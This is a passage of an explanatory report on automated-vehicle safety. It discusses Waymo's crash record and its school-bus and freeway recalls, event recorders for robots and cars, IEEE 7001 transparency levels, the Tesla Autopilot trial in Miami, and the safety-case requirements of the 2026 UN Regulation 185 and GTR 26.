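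The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared federal reports on automated vehicles with police records for human drivers. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which required judgement. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Allowing only for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%.

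According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, although the sample was small. Both sets of figures support the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash much less often than the average human driver on the streets where they operate. That average includes drunk and tired drivers, and Waymo acknowledges that it lacks the mileage data for a similar comparison with sober drivers or taxis.

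It is much harder to say how much of the improvement comes from the architecture. The record reflects the whole service, including the sensors, maps, choice of streets and remote staff. It also combines years of different software. In October 2024, Waymo's *Behind the Innovation* still presented the foundation model as part of its next generation of AI, so some of the 271.3 million miles probably predate the current design. There is also no comparable fleet without a validation layer. The IIHS researchers couldn't calculate rates for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

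### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them. In the incident that prompted a federal investigation, a car drove around the front of a bus and along its other side while students were getting off.

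The explanation that Waymo gave in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) involves two parts of the software that worked badly together:

1. The car slowed or stopped for the bus, as it should.
2. New software for predicting other road users' behaviour led the system to conclude that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. An older feature, which stops the car from obstructing such vehicles, made it move on.
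4. The car passed the bus before the lights and stop arm had gone off.

The older feature had caused no such trouble before the August 2025 release changed the predictions, so testing either part alone might have revealed nothing. The missing requirement is that staying stopped for a school bus must take priority over keeping out of its way. A tester can check this by feeding the planner a false prediction that the car is blocking the bus. Waymo changed the priority in an update that it had installed on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations related to the defect and no collisions.

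The recall report doesn't mention the validation layer. If the layer was active in these cars, it let through paths that broke a traffic law. It may have had no rule about school buses, or it may have received the same misleading prediction as the planner. These explanations call for different remedies, but extra sensors wouldn't help in either case, because the cars had already detected the buses and begun to yield.

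Waymo announced the recall in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, though authorities in Texas had asked it to. The violations continued after the recall, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 in total by late January, according to Education Week (2026).

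One of the later incidents had a different cause, a remote agent's error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

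A stronger design would treat the two answers differently, because a wrong "Yes" makes the car wait longer than it needs to, while a wrong "No" could kill a child. The validation layer could keep the car stopped while its own cameras detect flashing red lights, or require a second agent to confirm a "No". A tester can check this by deliberately giving the car a wrong "No" and seeing whether it stays stopped.

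Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. This comparison is relevant to the overall risk, but it doesn't excuse the defect, because a software error, unlike one driver's violation, can recur in every car in the fleet that meets the same situation.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked. Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations cover only violations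 that someone recorded and the police pursued.

None of these violations would show up in the crash comparison, because no car hit anyone. The defective software was in wide use for about eight weeks, in which the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles, and the crash rate would have been the same without the defect. Averaging over miles can also make a serious problem look tiny, so safety officials should ask for the percentage of stopped school buses that the cars illegally pass. If a fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses in 20 million miles and illegally passes 20 of them, it commits one violation per million miles but fails at 1% of the buses.

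Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo issued a recall in November after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Waymo had no final fix, so it restricted the cars' operational design domain by keeping them off freeways in the meantime. The human crash rates in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways, so better results on city streets are no evidence that the cars can recognise a closed freeway lane. The comparison also doesn't count the cars that blocked San Francisco's streets during the power cut.

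Waymo would have to measure the validation layer directly to find out what it contributes. It could publish how often the layer rejects a path and how many of the rejected paths would have led to a crash in simulation. It could also count the dangerous paths that the layer approved, but this would require evidence from outside its own software, such as recordings of its cars from the cameras on Austin's school buses.

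## Recorders and explanations: traceability in vehicles and robots

Waymo's computers hold most of the evidence about what its cars do. The same is true of most robots and automated vehicles, so outsiders can learn what happened in an accident only if the machine recorded it and someone releases the recording. This makes transparency essential, and it is the most common principle in AI ethics. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey that found it in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines. To apply this principle to a machine, designers need requirements for the components that record, store and release data.

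### A flight recorder for robots

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that all robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) explains that the box is called "ethical" because it would be unethical not to have one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that such a recorder would let investigators discover "exactly why" a robot made a wrong decision, but noted that researchers still had to work out what to record, how often, over what period and how to protect privacy.

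*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for recorders in robots that interact with people, which answers some of these questions. The recorder stores time-stamped sensor readings, the commands sent to each motor, the positions the motors actually reached, and the robot's decisions. An investigator can compare the commands with the actual positions to tell a bad decision from a jammed motor. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. A tester can check this by disconnecting the recorder or making it send nonsense, and confirming that the robot behaves as before.

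When a recorder's memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. A recorder with room for 100,000 records covers about 28 hours if it writes one a second, but less than three hours if it writes ten. If someone falls in the evening and a neighbour finds them the next morning, the faster recorder will have overwritten its record of the fall, unless something told it to stop overwriting. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep only 30 seconds.

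The draft leaves two large gaps. Nearly all the operational fields are optional, including the field for the robot's decision and the reason for it, so a robot could conform while recording almost nothing useful. The draft also specifies a non-cryptographic checksum for each record, a short code calculated from the record's contents. This reveals accidental damage, but a manufacturer could still edit a record and calculate a new checksum. A digital signature from a separate, protected chip would make such editing much harder.

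The draft also suggests that a robot could use its recorder to answer a user who asks why it just did something. As the draft acknowledges in a footnote, this would break the one-way rule, because the robot's controller would have to read from the recorder. A separate program working from a copy of the log would avoid the problem.

### Staged accidents

Winfield's project, RoboTIPS, tested the recorder by staging accidents with volunteers and asking investigators who hadn't witnessed the accidents to find the cause. The 2022 accident involved a care robot that failed to raise the alarm after an elderly person fell. In 2023 it was a toy dog that misbehaved because of a software virus. RoboTIPS reports that the investigators correctly identified the robot's role in the first case and the cause of the toy's misbehaviour in the second.

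The 2024 test is more informative because parts of it went wrong. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) describe a warehouse worker, "Paul", who wears a powered frame that helps him lift boxes. He scuffles with a colleague, who falls and hurts his back. Later, Paul goes back to work unsupervised, and a box drops on his face. The recorder took 12 measurements once a second and sent them to a laptop.

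The log was decisive in the falling-box case, where every value went to zero at the time of the accident. The investigators concluded that the frame had lost power, which was what the organisers had planned, and recommended a fail-safe to prevent it from freezing under load. But a broken recorder could also have produced the zeros, so the team now wants a "heartbeat" record that confirms the robot is switched on and working. The recorder probably also needs its own power supply, since one that shares the robot's battery stops when the power fails, which is when investigators most need the data.

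What happened in the scuffle remained unclear. The log showed no arm movement, which suggested that Paul hadn't pushed his colleague, but his muscle readings were missing because of an unplanned fault. Even with them, the evidence would have been weak. If a push lasts 0.3 seconds and the arm then returns to its place, a recorder that takes one sample a second has a 30% chance of catching it. A recorder must therefore sample fast enough to capture the shortest event that investigators may need to see.

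An advantage of these tests is that the organisers know the true cause and can check the investigators' answers. However, the same project designed both the recorder and the accidents, and no second team tried to solve the cases without the log, so it is hard to tell how much the recorder helped. The 2024 investigators found the data difficult to interpret. They thought they should have read the log before interviewing witnesses, but also warned that logs can be persuasive even when they record only part of what happened.

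A recorder also misses events that the robot fails to detect. In the fictional case on which the care-robot test was based, a cleaner's disinfectant has damaged the robot's sensors and the robot's connection to the home's other sensors keeps failing, so the log contains no record of the fall. The investigators understand why only after interviewing the cleaner and finding the connection failures in the log.

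### IEEE 7001 and a hospital vacuum cleaner

The standard IEEE 7001-2021 (IEEE, 2022), from a working group that Winfield chaired, lets an assessor grade a machine's transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At each level, the assessor checks whether the machine or its documentation has a particular feature.

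In the 2021 draft, a robot reaches level 1 for users if it has a manual that describes its behaviour, and level 2 if the manual is an interactive simulation. Level 3 requires a function that explains the robot's last action, and level 4 requires one that answers questions about what the robot would do in a given situation.

Winfield and his co-authors apply the draft to a fictional company that wants to sell its robot vacuum cleaner to hospitals. Suppose that one of these robots knocks over a patient. The levels for investigators build on each other, and each would add something to the inquiry:

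| Level | What the draft requires | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recording and playback of the situation around the robot | Where the patient and the robot were |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs | Whether a sensor registered the patient and whether the robot tried to stop |
| 3 | A log in an established format that includes high-level decisions | Whether the robot had decided to keep cleaning, turn or go back to its charger |
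| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Whether it had taken the patient's walking frame for furniture |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | The same facts, with less risk of misreading them |

The company chooses level 3 for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. It also decides that the log will contain no personal data. These decisions are hard to reconcile, because level 3 includes level 1, and a recording of a hospital corridor shows patients. The company could record distance readings instead of video, but these might not reveal whether the robot hit a person or a trolley.

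The company chooses levels 1 and 2 for users, and level 2 for the public, with lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing. Certifiers get a simulation of the robot (level 3), and lawyers get complete records of the company's quality and ethics procedures (level 4). The company has to justify why it goes no higher for each audience. This is probably the most useful part of the exercise, because a hospital can then dispute the decision to leave out the reasons for the robot's actions.

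Compliance with IEEE 7001 means very little, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. A decent user manual is enough for a robot to qualify. Winfield and colleagues consider a claim of compliance misleading on its own and want companies to state the level reached for every audience. The standard leaves the level each machine needs to a separate assessment of its ethical risks.

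### What the UN recorder has to keep

The DSSAD, the UN's recorder for automated driving, is a narrower device with firmer requirements. The UN's forum for vehicle rules endorsed guidance on it in June 2025, according to UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025), and working groups then wrote recording requirements into the UN rules of June 2026. (UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the forum.) GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such documents, summarises the guidance as requiring two kinds of data:

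| Data | When the system records them | Contents | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event records | Whenever such an event happens | Time-stamped entries for switching automated driving on or off, leaving the operational design domain, and fallback responses | Establishing who was driving and whether the fallback worked as specified |
| Time series | Around a trigger, such as a collision | The vehicle's motion and sensor information | Reconstructing the crash |

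A correction to the draft regulation, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), required images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) notes that the final text amended the recording specifications, presumably to include this change.

Storage needs explain much of the difference between the two kinds. If an event record takes up 50 bytes and a car writes 100 a day, a year of records fits into less than 2 megabytes. Eight cameras that each take ten images a second, at 0.2 megabytes an image, would produce about 220 megabytes in 14 seconds and 58 gigabytes in an hour.

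The crashes at Tempe and San Francisco test whether the 14 seconds are enough. Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, so the images would have covered the whole encounter. In San Francisco, a recording triggered by the impact would have missed the woman's first steps onto the crossing, 7.9 seconds before the impact. It would also have missed the last 1.8 seconds of the dragging, unless a later event had triggered another recording. A better rule would be to record until the vehicle has stood still for ten seconds, with an upper limit to protect the memory.

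The choice of trigger matters as much as the length of the recording. The industry associations OICA and CLEPA object in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that several proposed triggers for lorries and buses, including sudden deceleration, are unreliable signs of a crash. They consider sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger if the vehicle has to store the data for several months. The objection is reasonable, since frequent false triggers fill the memory. But if only a collision triggers storage, the recorder keeps no images of near misses, or of a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport consultancy TRL, includes near misses and emergency manoeuvres among the events that investigators should be able to understand from the data.

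Manufacturers, owners and authorities need different access. Under a draft text summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, people must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data are in the car or on a server. The car's display must also show when automated driving was switched on and off, although data-protection rules may restrict access to the exact times. According to UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), the notes of a February meeting, the working group had not yet settled whether the storage must resist fire or how the DSSAD should fit with the event data recorders in ordinary cars.

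### From what happened to why

Uber's test car in Tempe recorded its object classifications and predicted paths, which let investigators discover that the software discarded a woman's past positions whenever it changed her label. Images, speeds and braking alone would have shown the car approaching her in plain view without slowing down, but not this fault. The UN working group has agreed on definitions for recording detected objects, which should at least reveal a label that keeps changing, though a list of objects still omits what the planner did with them.

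When programmers write the decision rules, they can make the program record the reason for each decision. Winfield's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (Robohub, 2021) gives the example of a small robot whose log contains a code for "turn left", the angle of 40 degrees, and the words "avoid obstacle right". The reason is trustworthy because the program turns left only in the branch that handles an obstacle on the right. A learned planner has no such branch, and its decision to turn left results from the combined effect of millions of parameters. Any explanation it gives for the turn is a further output, which can be wrong even when the turn was correct.

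A recorder is more useful if it saves what engineers need to repeat the decision: the exact sensor input, the versions of the software and map, and any random numbers the planner used. Engineers can then rerun the planner, changing one thing at a time. Winfield and colleagues recommend this kind of counterfactual test for accident investigation in general. Under the test, one event counts as a cause of another only if the second would not have happened without the first.

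If a car brakes and gives "pedestrian ahead" as its reason, engineers can test that explanation by deleting the pedestrian from the recorded input and running the planner again. If the car no longer brakes, the explanation passes the test. If it still brakes, perhaps for a shadow on the road, the explanation was probably wrong. The test can mislead when there are two sufficient causes, such as a pedestrian and a red light, because removing either one changes nothing. Engineers then have to remove both and put them back separately. Deleting someone from camera images can also leave traces that affect the planner.

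This suggests an explanation requirement that a regulator could check. In a sample of recorded decisions with a single stated cause, removing that cause must change the action in, say, 95% of cases. IEEE 7001 has no such test. Its definition of transparency requires "honest" information, but at level 3 for users the assessor only has to establish that the robot has a function that explains its last action. A robot that always gives plausible but false explanations could therefore pass.

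False explanations may be worse than none. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. They also report that the working group disagreed over whether a machine should interpret its own log, since the interpretation can introduce errors. Raw data and a way to replay them are probably more useful to an investigator than the machine's own explanation. A frightened user of a care robot, however, needs a short answer immediately and cannot check it.

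### Recording and privacy

The same details that make a log useful to investigators also make it intrusive. A care robot with a full ethical black box stores sound and pictures from someone's home. To limit this intrusion in ordinary cars, the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, the driver's details, and the date and time of the crash from the data that event data recorders store.

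This example only partly applies to a DSSAD. Its main purpose is to establish whether a person or the system was driving at a particular moment, and without the time nobody can match its records to a speed camera's record or a witness's account. The images are even harder to anonymise, because blurring a pedestrian's face may remove the evidence that she was looking at the car and expected it to stop.

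Designers can reduce the conflict by limiting who sees the data and for how long, instead of limiting what the sensors record. The car can overwrite images after a few seconds unless a trigger occurs, and encrypt what it keeps so that only an authorised investigator can open it. The owner can check the event records without seeing pictures of strangers. This protects people fairly well when no trigger occurs, but it does not protect bystanders near a crash.

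### The Tesla trial in Florida

Encryption and access rules also give power to whoever holds the keys, as a case in Miami illustrates. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

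The data were in dispute long before the trial. The car had sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the impact, but Tesla told the plaintiffs it didn't have the data they were asking for. A specialist working for the plaintiffs eventually recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla then found its own copy and denied deliberately hiding anything. The plaintiffs could use the data to reconstruct what the system had detected before the crash.

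In August 2025 a federal jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The case was still before a federal appeals court in July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report based on the US site Electrek. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million based on the $43 million figure. They argue that excessive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied a cap in Florida law.

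The UN's recording rules for automated driving systems wouldn't cover Autopilot, because a driver has to supervise it, but their approach would still have helped. If the plaintiffs had been able to read the car's memory through a public interface, they would have needed neither Tesla's cooperation nor a specialist. After uploading its data, the car should also be required to keep a copy in protected memory and give the owner a signed receipt listing the files. The manufacturer would then find it hard to claim that the data had never existed. A tester can check both requirements by triggering a simulated crash, cutting the connection to the server and trying to read the car's memory.

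### Someone who can demand an answer

Tesla's data became evidence because the plaintiffs had a right to sue and a court could order the company to respond. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, regard this kind of relationship as the core of accountability. The term is vague, and they cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 conceptions of it. But most accounts include someone who has to justify their conduct and someone else who is entitled to demand the justification and to impose a sanction if it is inadequate.

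They describe a three-phase process in which one side provides information, the two sides debate it, and the other side reaches a judgement. A recorder contributes only to the first phase. In Miami, the recovered data provided the information, the lawyers argued over it, and the jury gave its judgement. Cruise's regulators could also ask further questions about the San Francisco crash and suspend permits. Without those powers, the video of the dragging might have had no consequences.

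Few robots outside transport have anyone in that position. In the fictional care-robot case, the family has a log it can't read and depends on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why nobody called for help. Winfield and colleagues ask whom such a family should call. An obvious answer is an independent body like those that investigate air accidents, with the right to open the recorder, question the developer and publish recommendations. Investigating every minor incident would be expensive, so the body would have to leave those to the companies and hospitals involved, much as airlines and hospitals already investigate most of their own.

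Air-accident investigators also avoid assigning blame, so that pilots and engineers speak openly. Courts want the same records to decide who pays damages. Investigators can promise people confidentiality, but logs are hard to keep out of a lawsuit, so a manufacturer that expects to be sued has a reason to record as little as possible. As long as the field for a robot's reasons is optional, only the companies that fill it in produce evidence against themselves.

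## The United Nations rules of 2026: the safety case as a legal requirement

Makers of automated road vehicles will soon have to produce such evidence in many countries. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two instruments on automated driving systems. They require manufacturers to write a safety case, fit a recorder and report on how their vehicles perform in traffic. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the instruments took roughly ten years to prepare.

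UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) share a technical foundation but differ in legal force. Inside Global Tech (2026) explains that Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Members that apply the regulation recognise each other's type-approvals. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada, and is only a template for national rules. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member should start a process to incorporate all or part of such a template, and a member that can't do so has to explain why in writing.

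Both instruments apply from SAE Level 3 upwards. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, so it does not apply to pavement delivery robots.

Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027, six months after the United Nations (2026) notified treaty members of it on 30 July 2026, unless more than a fifth of them object. Individual members can also decline to apply it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had forecast that the rules would take effect in about a month. Because the regulation is not yet in force, no authority can have approved a vehicle under it. The official guidance on interpreting both instruments is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for its adoption, so authorities will probably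 have to apply the regulation without it for some weeks.

### Outcomes, processes and a few components

The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record how a co-chair of the drafting group described the rules in March 2026. They rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass marks. The table sorts the main requirements by whether they fix an outcome the vehicle must achieve, a process the manufacturer must follow, or a feature of the architecture:

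| Requirement | What the rules ask for | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in nominal situations | Obey traffic rules, respond to other road users and emergency vehicles, and don't disrupt traffic unreasonably | Outcome |
| Driving in critical situations | Avoid collisions or reduce their severity, and respond safely after one | Outcome |
| Failures and the edge of the operational design domain | Hand over to a user or carry out a fallback | Outcome, with indirect effects on the architecture |
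| Handover to a user | Check that the person is awake and correctly seated | Architecture, since the vehicle needs a way to monitor the person |
| Recorder | Fit a DSSAD | Architecture |
| Safety management system | Manage risks over the whole life of the system and submit to audits | Process |
| Test environments | Show that simulations, track tests and road trials give credible results | Process |
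| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Process |
| Monitoring and reporting | Collect data in service and report serious events | Process |

Only the requirements for a recorder and for monitoring the user clearly call for particular components. The manufacturer decides whether to add a second kind of sensor, a separate checker for planned paths or an independent emergency brake. The fallback requirement narrows the choice somewhat, because if a fault stops the main computer, something else has to steer and brake.

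The demands on driving are broad. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US car industry's trade body, the January 2026 draft of the GTR states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". The Alliance objects that no system can achieve this, since sensors get blocked and other people behave unpredictably. The objection is only partly convincing, because a car that another driver hits from behind has not caused the collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety makes the same distinction, but it needs a formula and agreed braking values to establish who caused a crash, whereas the draft only has a footnote acknowledging that causation is complex.

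The duty to obey traffic rules covers dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus. The trade body replies that American traffic laws differ between states and often require judgement, so a federal standard can't simply incorporate them. This is more a problem for drafters of federal law than for engineers, since a robotaxi in Texas has to obey Texas law anyway.

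The draft requires a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". Cruise's robotaxi would not have dragged the woman in San Francisco if it had followed this rule. Industry points out that help can take a long time to arrive in some parts of the United States, and that a car waiting in the lane of an unlit motorway is itself in danger. Still, the requirement is easy to test, and an exception for fast roads would address much of the objection.

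Even definitions affect what the perception system has to detect. In May 2026 the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) reports that some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question, noting that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour.

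For vehicles that hand control back to a person, the draft leaves "awake" and "correctly seated" largely undefined. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed more precise conditions, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The person would have to be in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately. The system would give up control gradually, strengthen its warnings if the person ignored them, and carry out a fallback if time ran out. A tester could check these conditions by having an actor pretend to be asleep.

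Audits of the safety management system could easily become checks of paperwork. In July 2026 the drafters of the guidance considered asking whether training plans exist, instead of expecting staff to actively develop their competence. Another proposal replaced "effective communication channels" with "the existence of communication channels". Cruise had such a channel, yet its first reports to regulators left out the dragging. An auditor would learn more by tracing a few real warnings to see who acted on them.

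The requirement for credible test environments matters because a simulation can overstate a vehicle's performance. Suppose a car stops in 24 m in simulation but needs 28 m on a track. If it passes a simulated test with 2 m to spare, it would probably fail the same test on the track. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft regulates even the qualifications of simulation staff but never states how much validation is sufficient. The lack of a threshold seems the more serious fault, because a well-qualified team can still stop testing too early.

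Some of Regulation 185's requirements and assessment provisions also don't match. In September 2026 the UK listed requirements that have no specific provision in the assessment section, as well as assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement. Until the forum resolves these mismatches, two authorities could assess the same vehicle differently.

### One requirement, from legal text to evidence

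The fallback requirement, for example, leaves much for the manufacturer to specify. When a vehicle leaves its operational design domain, it must aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) clarifies that this applies whether or not the system can ask a person to take over. The rules call the resulting state a "mitigated risk condition", which avoids the misleading word "minimal".

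Take a driverless shuttle on a country road whose operational design domain excludes dense fog. The numbers are illustrative. Fog comes down, and the sensors can now detect a stationary car reliably only up to 40 m ahead. The manufacturer considers the lane unsafe for stopping, because a driver behind might not see the shuttle. There is a lay-by every 500 m, so the shuttle may have to drive up to 500 m in conditions it wasn't designed for. If it responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², its speed v in metres per second must satisfy

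0.5v + v²/8 ≤ 40,

which gives 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. At that speed it reaches the lay-by within about 31 seconds. The sentence about a safe location has now produced requirements for several components:

| Stage | What it contains for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Legal text | After leaving the operational design domain, aim to stop in a safe location |
| Manufacturer's interpretation | Drive to the next lay-by; stop in the lane only if the view shrinks below 40 m or the lay-by is full |
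| Requirements for components | A monitor measures visibility and limits the speed to 16 m/s; the map lists every lay-by; the sensors detect a stationary car at 40 m in fog |
| Evidence | Simulated drives with different fog, traffic and occupied lay-bys; track tests in artificial fog to check the simulation; supervised road trials |
| Assessment | The authority examines the argument, checks the credibility of the simulation and may repeat some of the tests |
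| After approval | The manufacturer reports cases in which the shuttle fails to reach a safe state |

The assessor then has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a European Commission proposal for the guidance relates "sufficient" to the scope of the tests on the fallback response. The proposal encourages the manufacturer to explain its choice of scenarios and justify their number, but drops references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

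The number of tests limits how low a failure rate a manufacturer can demonstrate. If the shuttle passes 60 independent and representative tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. It would need to pass about 300 to show a rate below 1%. The Commission's emphasis on scenarios is sensible, since 300 runs in the same fog towards the same empty lay-by would prove very little. A manufacturer could explain how its tests vary and also state the failure rates they rule out.

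Other parts of the guidance on fallbacks remain unsettled. UNECE lists a proposal to delete an explanation of how fallbacks differ between the two kinds of system, because the experts hadn't fully explored those differences. Canada wants the safety case to describe "possible vehicle resting positions", such as the lane, the shoulder or a parking spot.

The reporting guidance has a related gap. In July 2026 the drafters added the example of a vehicle that doesn't reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes, but they removed text about the choice of stopping place. If a shuttle follows its safety case and stops just past a blind bend, that might therefore not count as a failure. The group agreed to consider later what should happen if the stopping place contributes to a collision.

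### The competent and careful human driver

Regulation 185 requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver" (quoted in the UK Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles*, 2026). This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, but it isn't obviously the right one. When an earlier UK government proposed it, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, and some wanted a more ambitious standard.

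According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the draft guidance treats the phrase as a general concept. The manufacturer has to explain how it determines and applies the standard, and how it accounts for national differences. It can compare the system with a reference driver, assess the system's behaviour, or combine several approaches. The guidance does not presume that any of these is better.

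The choice can decide whether a crash counts against the system. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead of a car, and every reference driver brakes at 7 m/s²:

| Reference driver | Speed | Reaction time | Stopping distance | Could this driver avoid the pedestrian? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to react | 14 m/s | 0.75 s | 24.5 m | Yes |
| Slower to react | 14 m/s | 1.5 s | 35 m | No |
| Slower to react, but slows down where people might step out | 10 m/s | 1.5 s | 22 m | Yes |

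The slower driver who doesn't anticipate the danger hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. A manufacturer that chose this reference driver could argue that its car met the standard even if it hit the pedestrian at the same speed. The driver in the last row reacts just as slowly but anticipates the danger and stops in time, so a model that covers only reaction and braking leaves out much of what makes a driver careful. The models in an earlier UN regulation had already failed to match real competent drivers.

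Several authorities prefer to assess behaviour. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, is considering a definition for lane-keeping systems under which the driver must be good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The UK proposes ten principles, such as responding to hazards proactively and adapting to the weather. An authority can test such behaviour before any vehicle carries passengers. However, a driving test relies on people being fairly consistent. An examiner who watches someone drive well for an hour can assume they would also recognise a fire engine parked across the road. Software can drive just as well for an hour and still not recognise the fire engine, so an authority has to test it in many more situations than it would a person.

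The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target because trial fleets are too small to produce statistically significant results. A rough calculation supports this. Waymo's comparison puts the human rate at 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles. At that rate, 100 cars driving 50,000 miles each in a year would have about one such crash between them, and a fleet no safer than ordinary drivers would have a 35% chance of finishing the year without one. A target would make more sense later, as a check on large fleets, and the UK minister has to report on their performance every year.

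One of the UK principles comes close to the EU's fairness requirement. Under it, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but the text doesn't define "disproportionate" with a figure. The department left out explainability because it considers other parts of the law better suited to cover it.

### Who checks the safety case?

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, considers the benchmark insufficient without objective criteria for judging whether a system meets it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation makes the same complaint, but they want very different remedies.

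Consumer Reports wants someone other than the manufacturer to assess each safety case, such as the regulator or independent experts. Otherwise, it warns, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system is safe enough. It also reports a survey in which 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported it. A test with a child-sized dummy at a fixed distance at night, for example, would give at least one part of the benchmark an objective measure.

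The trade body wants regulators to rely for now on the principle that a system must be free from unreasonable risk, although "unreasonable" is no easier to measure than "careful". The draft requires an independent review but does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, and the trade body wants companies to be able to use internal reviewers who are suitably separate from the project. The Nimrod case is a reason for caution, because even an outside adviser failed to stop a bad safety case.

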